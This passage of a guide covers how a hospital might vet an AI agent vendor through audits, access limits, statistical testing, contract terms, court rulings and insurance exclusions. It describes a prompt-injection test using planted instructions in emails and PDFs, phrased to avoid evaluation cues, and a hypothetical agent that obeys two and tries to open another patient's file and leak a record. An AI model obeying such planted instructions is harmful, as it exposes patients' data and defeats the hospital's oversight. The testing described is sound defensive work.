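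Few firms can audit against AIUC-1 so far. Schellman became the first, BSI audits the operational controls, and Sensiba's accreditation is provisional. With so few auditors, buyers can't easily tell a strict one from a lenient one. More auditors would not necessarily help, because if dozens competed for the work, vendors could choose the most lenient, as they can with SOC 2. AIUC runs the technical tests whichever auditor the vendor picks. A second laboratory that repeated some of those tests, without payment from the vendor or AIUC, would give buyers better evidence than ten more auditors reviewing paperwork.

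## What should a buyer check, test and put in the contract?

A buyer should check whether the vendor's documents cover the agent it is buying, test that agent on the buyer's own cases and settle in the contract who pays for mistakes. The review below is an invented example, in which a hospital group with 400,000 patients on file considers an agent with an asking price of $240,000 a year. The group finishes checking the documents and the agent's access before giving the agent any real patient data.

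### The documents

The hospital starts with the full SOC 2 report, because the vendor already has it and reading it takes an afternoon. The auditor gave an unqualified opinion covering twelve months. But the system description covers the vendor's older mail-sorting product and doesn't mention the agent or its billing connector.

The vendor explains that the same employees run both products in the same cloud account, so the tests on leavers and cloud settings are still useful. The agent has its own database and release process, so the tests on deletion and software changes don't cover them. The hospital asks for the missing evidence: a list of who can read prompts, the approvals for the last three releases, and the result of the latest attempt to restore the database from a backup. It also asks the vendor to promise that the next audit will include the agent, and to let the hospital leave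 the contract if it doesn't. If the vendor refuses both requests, the hospital should choose another vendor.

The hospital and vendor next address the gap in the subprocessor list, which is that the monitoring company receives full prompts without a BAA. The vendor could sign a BAA with the company, but chooses to stop sending it prompts and tool results. To check this, the hospital sends a letter about an invented patient with a very unusual name through the system, then watches on a shared screen as the vendor searches the monitoring account for that name. The search finds nothing there, but the same search finds the letter in the vendor's own database, which shows that the search works.

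The hospital also asks who can connect to the agent's search index. Serviceaide, which sells AI agents, faces lawsuits over a database that allegedly left the data of 483,126 people open to the public between 19 September and 15 November 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI company sued over breach affecting New York health system patients*. The data came from Catholic Health, a hospital network in Buffalo. Rattigan's *AI Service Provider Faces Class Actions Over Catholic Health Data Breach* reports that the database ran on Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of text. With the vendor's permission, the hospital's IT staff can take a few minutes to try to reach the index from an outside computer.

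### The agent's account

The hospital's IT staff then log in to the patient records with the agent's account and find that they can open all 400,000 files. The vendor's installation guide lists "read access to patient records" as a requirement, and an administrator had picked the closest matching role.

This is the most serious finding of the review, and the hospital can fix it without the vendor. The hospital limits the agent's account to patients with an open case, about 10,000 at a time, and to the fields each task needs. Someone who stole the agent's token could then reach 2.5% of the files instead of all of them. If the records system can't restrict an account this way, the hospital can route the agent's requests through a small program that checks the case number and returns only the permitted fields.

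Regulators look at these basics too. In September 2026, the genetic testing company Ambry agreed to pay $700,000 over a 2020 phishing attack that may have exposed 225,370 people's data, according to Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*. The alleged failures were an inadequate risk analysis, no procedures for ending people's access when they left, and no unique user IDs. The hospital should record its own findings in the risk analysis that HIPAA requires.

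The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the same advice in stronger terms, telling organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker acted through the agent's own account.

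The guidance goes further and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out the hospital's purchase, since every referral letter is sensitive. But the advice isn't binding, and letting an agent draft letters for a clerk to check is much less risky than letting it bill patients. The hospital should still consider the guidance's suggestion that simplifying a process may be safer than automating it. A web form for referrals might remove much of the work.

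There is no finished federal checklist for the rest. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how to set "least privilege", the minimum access a task needs, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. NIST is also writing sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described these as proposed in October 2026.

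### Testing the agent on known answers

The hospital can begin its trial with synthetic records, which describe invented patients. These contain no PHI, so the trial doesn't have to wait for a BAA. But synthetic records tend to be tidier than real ones, which include duplicate entries, scanned faxes and different patients with the same name and birth date. De-identified records keep more of these complications, and are an option if the hospital can remove identifying details from the free text well enough. Once the BAA is in place, the hospital can run the agent on cases its staff have already handled, with all outgoing actions turned off.

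Using old cases lets the hospital compare the agent's payment plans with the ones staff set up. A clerk can also mark each letter without knowing whether the agent or a colleague wrote it. Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down which mistakes count as serious. Otherwise, people who want the project to go ahead may excuse them.

Suppose the agent handles 300 old cases without a serious mistake. The calculation for an auditor's clean sample works here too:

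1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the agent handles 300 test cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, or 100 cases a month if it handles 10,000. If it fails once in the 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or 160 cases a month. Lowering the limit to 10 cases a month would require about 3,000 test cases without a failure. A clerk who spends ten minutes marking each case would need 500 hours instead of 50.

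The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the live work. If the hospital wrote 30 cases and made ten versions of each by changing the names, the agent would probably get all ten versions right or all ten wrong. The test would then count as only about 30 independent trials, and a clean result would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Rare problems need their own test. The hospital could collect 100 cases involving shared names, locked accounts and missing approval numbers, and report the result separately. If the agent passed all 100, that would rule out only failure rates above about 3% on such cases.

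To test how the agent handles planted instructions, the hospital writes 40 emails that try to make it do something wrong. Some put the instruction in white text, others in an attached PDF or what looks like an insurer's standard footer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that small changes in wording can alter the results of such tests, so the hospital runs several versions of each trick. It also keeps words such as "test" out of the emails so the model is less likely to recognise an evaluation.

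The hospital should count what the model tried to do separately from what happened. Suppose the agent obeys two of the 40 emails. In one case, it tries to open another patient's file, but the new access limits block it. In the other, it saves a draft that would send a patient's record to a stranger, and only the clerk can stop it from being sent. The hospital then lets the agent address drafts only to doctors and insurers already in its directory.

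To check permissions, a tester logs in as the agent and tries to open a closed case, read a colleague's psychiatric notes, change a bank account number and delete a log entry. One attempt at each is enough, because a setting that blocks the tester will also block the model until someone changes it. The hospital should repeat the tests after every update to the records system.

### Limits that work whatever the model does

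No affordable trial can show that the agent is safe enough to work alone, so the hospital also limits what a mistake can do.

| Task | What the agent's account can do | What happens before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a patient | Read listed fields for the open case | Code matches name, date of birth and record number |
| Read email | Read the referral and insurer mailboxes | Nothing further |
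| Reply to a doctor | Save a draft to a known address | A clerk reads and sends it |
| Set up a payment plan | Propose a plan | Code checks the total, then a clerk approves |
| Change bank details, delete records or edit logs | Nothing | Staff do it without the agent |

The Australian Signals Directorate says the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also recommends checking permissions at each request. A system that checks them only at start-up may keep acting on a permission the hospital has since withdrawn.

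If a clerk spends one minute on each of 10,000 letters a month, approval takes 167 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Even then, if the agent gets 100 letters wrong and the clerk catches 80%, 20 still go out. A clerk who has approved 400 good letters in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, so the hospital could add a few deliberately wrong drafts each week and see how many the clerk catches.

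The hospital needs its own logs as well. Its records, email and billing systems already log what the agent's account does, and the agent must not have permission to change those entries. The hospital should also get a copy of the vendor's traces, because without the prompts they contain, it may see that the agent changed a plan but not why.

The hospital can stop the agent by disabling the agent's account and cancelling its tokens. This works even if the vendor's dashboard is down or the vendor can't be reached. The hospital should practise this once during the trial, time it, and find out what happens to half-finished cases. It also needs a list of recent payment plans with their earlier values, so that staff can reverse the changes.

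### Who pays under the contract

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims, and a cap is the most a company will have to pay. Both matter more for an agent than for most software. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* explains that vendors often try to exclude responsibility for outputs that follow from the customer's prompts or data. Almost everything an agent does follows from the customer's data, so a broad exclusion could leave the hospital with an indemnity that covers very little.

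In the invented negotiation, the two sides start here:

| Term | Vendor's first draft | Hospital's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notice | 60 days | 72 hours after the vendor becomes aware |
| Indemnity | Copyright and patent claims only | Also data leaks and the agent's errors |
| Cap | One year's fees, $240,000 | $5 million for data leaks and harm to patients |
| Model changes | Whenever the vendor chooses | 30 days' notice, a retest and written consent |
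| Audit rights | The SOC 2 report each year | Also supplier BAAs, and traces after an incident |
| Exit | Deletion "within a reasonable time" | Live copies in 30 days, backups in 65, confirmed in writing |

The average healthcare breach cost $6.64 million, according to IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations, cited by Saul Ewing. The vendor's cap would cover less than 4% of that. The average is only a rough guide, since a few huge breaches can raise it, but it shows that a cap of one year's fees is far too low. Lawyers call a higher limit for particular risks a "supercap".

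A supercap protects the hospital only up to what the vendor can pay. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can't cover a $5 million claim, so ArentFox Schiff advises requiring cyber, professional and general liability insurance, plus cover for technology errors, and adding the hospital to the policies. Indemnities often cover only claims by outsiders, so the hospital should list its own costs separately, such as writing to patients and paying staff to correct patients' accounts.

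A warranty, a binding promise about how the product will perform, helps with mistakes that never lead to a lawsuit. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) includes the system's behaviour among the things vendors can warrant. The hospital could set its own test, allowing serious errors in no more than 1% of a monthly random sample, with a refund or a right to end the contract if the vendor exceeds that limit twice.

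A buyer may find it hard to get the right to approve model changes, because the model provider may retire the old version on its own schedule. A sample clause from ArentFox Schiff names the language models in an exhibit and requires the customer's written approval to change them. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* (2025) limits the approval right to significant changes and adds deadlines for reporting and fixing a drop in performance. A sensible compromise is to let the vendor make urgent security fixes immediately but require it to keep the old model running for 30 days before any other switch, so the hospital can repeat its 300 cases.

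The clause on deleting data when the contract ends should name the search index and each supplier that holds a copy. The hospital then closes the agent's account itself.

### What courts have decided

Companies have had little success in court when they blame their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount retroactively. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

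German courts have ruled similarly. A court in Hamm held two doctors responsible when the chatbot on their company's website falsely called them specialists, although it allowed an appeal (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). In May 2026, a Munich court issued an interim order holding Google directly liable for false statements about a publisher in its AI search summaries (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* reports that Google plans to appeal.

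DLA Piper had found no comparable US ruling by June 2026. But under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that someone else was partly at fault, so a California hospital could put some of the blame on its vendor.

A US appeals court addressed a related question in August 2026, in a dispute over whether Perplexity's AI agent could shop on Amazon for its users. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the court said the agent was "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", and that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the decision may give AI developers some protection. But the case concerned a computer-hacking law, and the court relied partly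 on screen information passing through the user's own device. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on a vendor's servers.

Vendors can be sued too. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software, was rejected for all of them and sued Workday instead of the employers. He argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that a June 2026 ruling let disability claims go forward. The court hasn't found that Workday discriminated, and the case rests on employment law, so it offers only limited guidance on what a patient could win from an AI agent vendor.

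The hospital should expect a wronged patient to sue it first. The contract then determines how much of the money it recovers from the vendor. The hospital also can't assume it can cancel a mistaken payment plan after the patient has accepted it, because US electronic-transactions law still applies when an agent makes an error, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

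### What insurance may exclude

Until recently, ordinary insurance policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick gives the examples of data breaches, covered by cyber policies, and software failures, covered by technology errors-and-omissions policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the broadest exclusion removes a general liability policy's cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

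That exclusion wouldn't change much for a wrong payment plan, since a general liability policy doesn't normally cover a purely financial loss. The exclusion could matter if the agent gave a patient dangerous advice about painkillers. For billing mistakes, an exclusion in the errors-and-omissions policy is the bigger threat. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies in 2025. Berkley's exclusion applies even when a policyholder fails to notice AI content produced by someone else.

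The wording of generative AI exclusions will cause arguments. If an agent drafts a harmful letter and a clerk approves it, the harm could be blamed on generative AI or on the clerk's carelessness. According to the blog Policyholder Pulse, the insurer Hamilton has used language that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI. That would probably exclude the claim in either case. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions. Brokers benefit when cover is easy to sell, but there was no leading court case as of July, which supports the warning.

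*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurance policies that don't mention AI could also leave claims in dispute. Before the agent goes live, the hospital should describe it to its insurer in writing and ask whether the policy covers a leaked record, a wrong bill and a harmful letter. It should also ask the vendor whether its own policies cover these, and repeat the question at each renewal.

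### What the review costs, and what a small buyer can do

The hospital's review might take 140 hours of staff time: 30 on documents, 20 on access and 90 on preparing and marking the tests. At an invented rate of $75 an hour, that is $10,500. Thirty hours of a lawyer's time, at an invented $500 an hour, adds $15,000. The total of $25,500 is about a tenth of the first year's fee. A hospital that has to build a test copy of its records system could easily spend several times as much. Marking the 300 cases again after a model change would cost about $3,750.

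A clinic with three doctors can't do all this and is unlikely to get a vendor to rewrite its contract. But it may have few enough cases to check every draft. At 200 cases a month and two minutes each, this takes less than seven hours a month. If none of the 600 drafts checked over three months contained a serious mistake, the rate of serious mistakes is probably below 0.5%, or one case a month, provided that the vendor hasn't changed the model during that time.

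The clinic should first ask whether its patient-records vendor sells a suitable feature, since that company already holds the data under a BAA. For any product it chooses, the clinic can spend an hour checking that the SOC 2 report names the product and that the BAA covers the plan it is buying. It can also deny the agent permission to make payments or to send or delete anything. If the vendor can't restrict the agent's account to the patients it is working on, the clinic can paste in the relevant text by hand, which is slower but means the agent can't open any files.

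A small credit union can follow much the same plan. It can let the agent read members' questions and draft answers, but leave every transfer to the online banking system, where members already have to log in and confirm it. Credit unions often share service companies, so several could split the cost of one review. Each would still have to check its own agent's permissions, because the settings may differ from one credit union to another.
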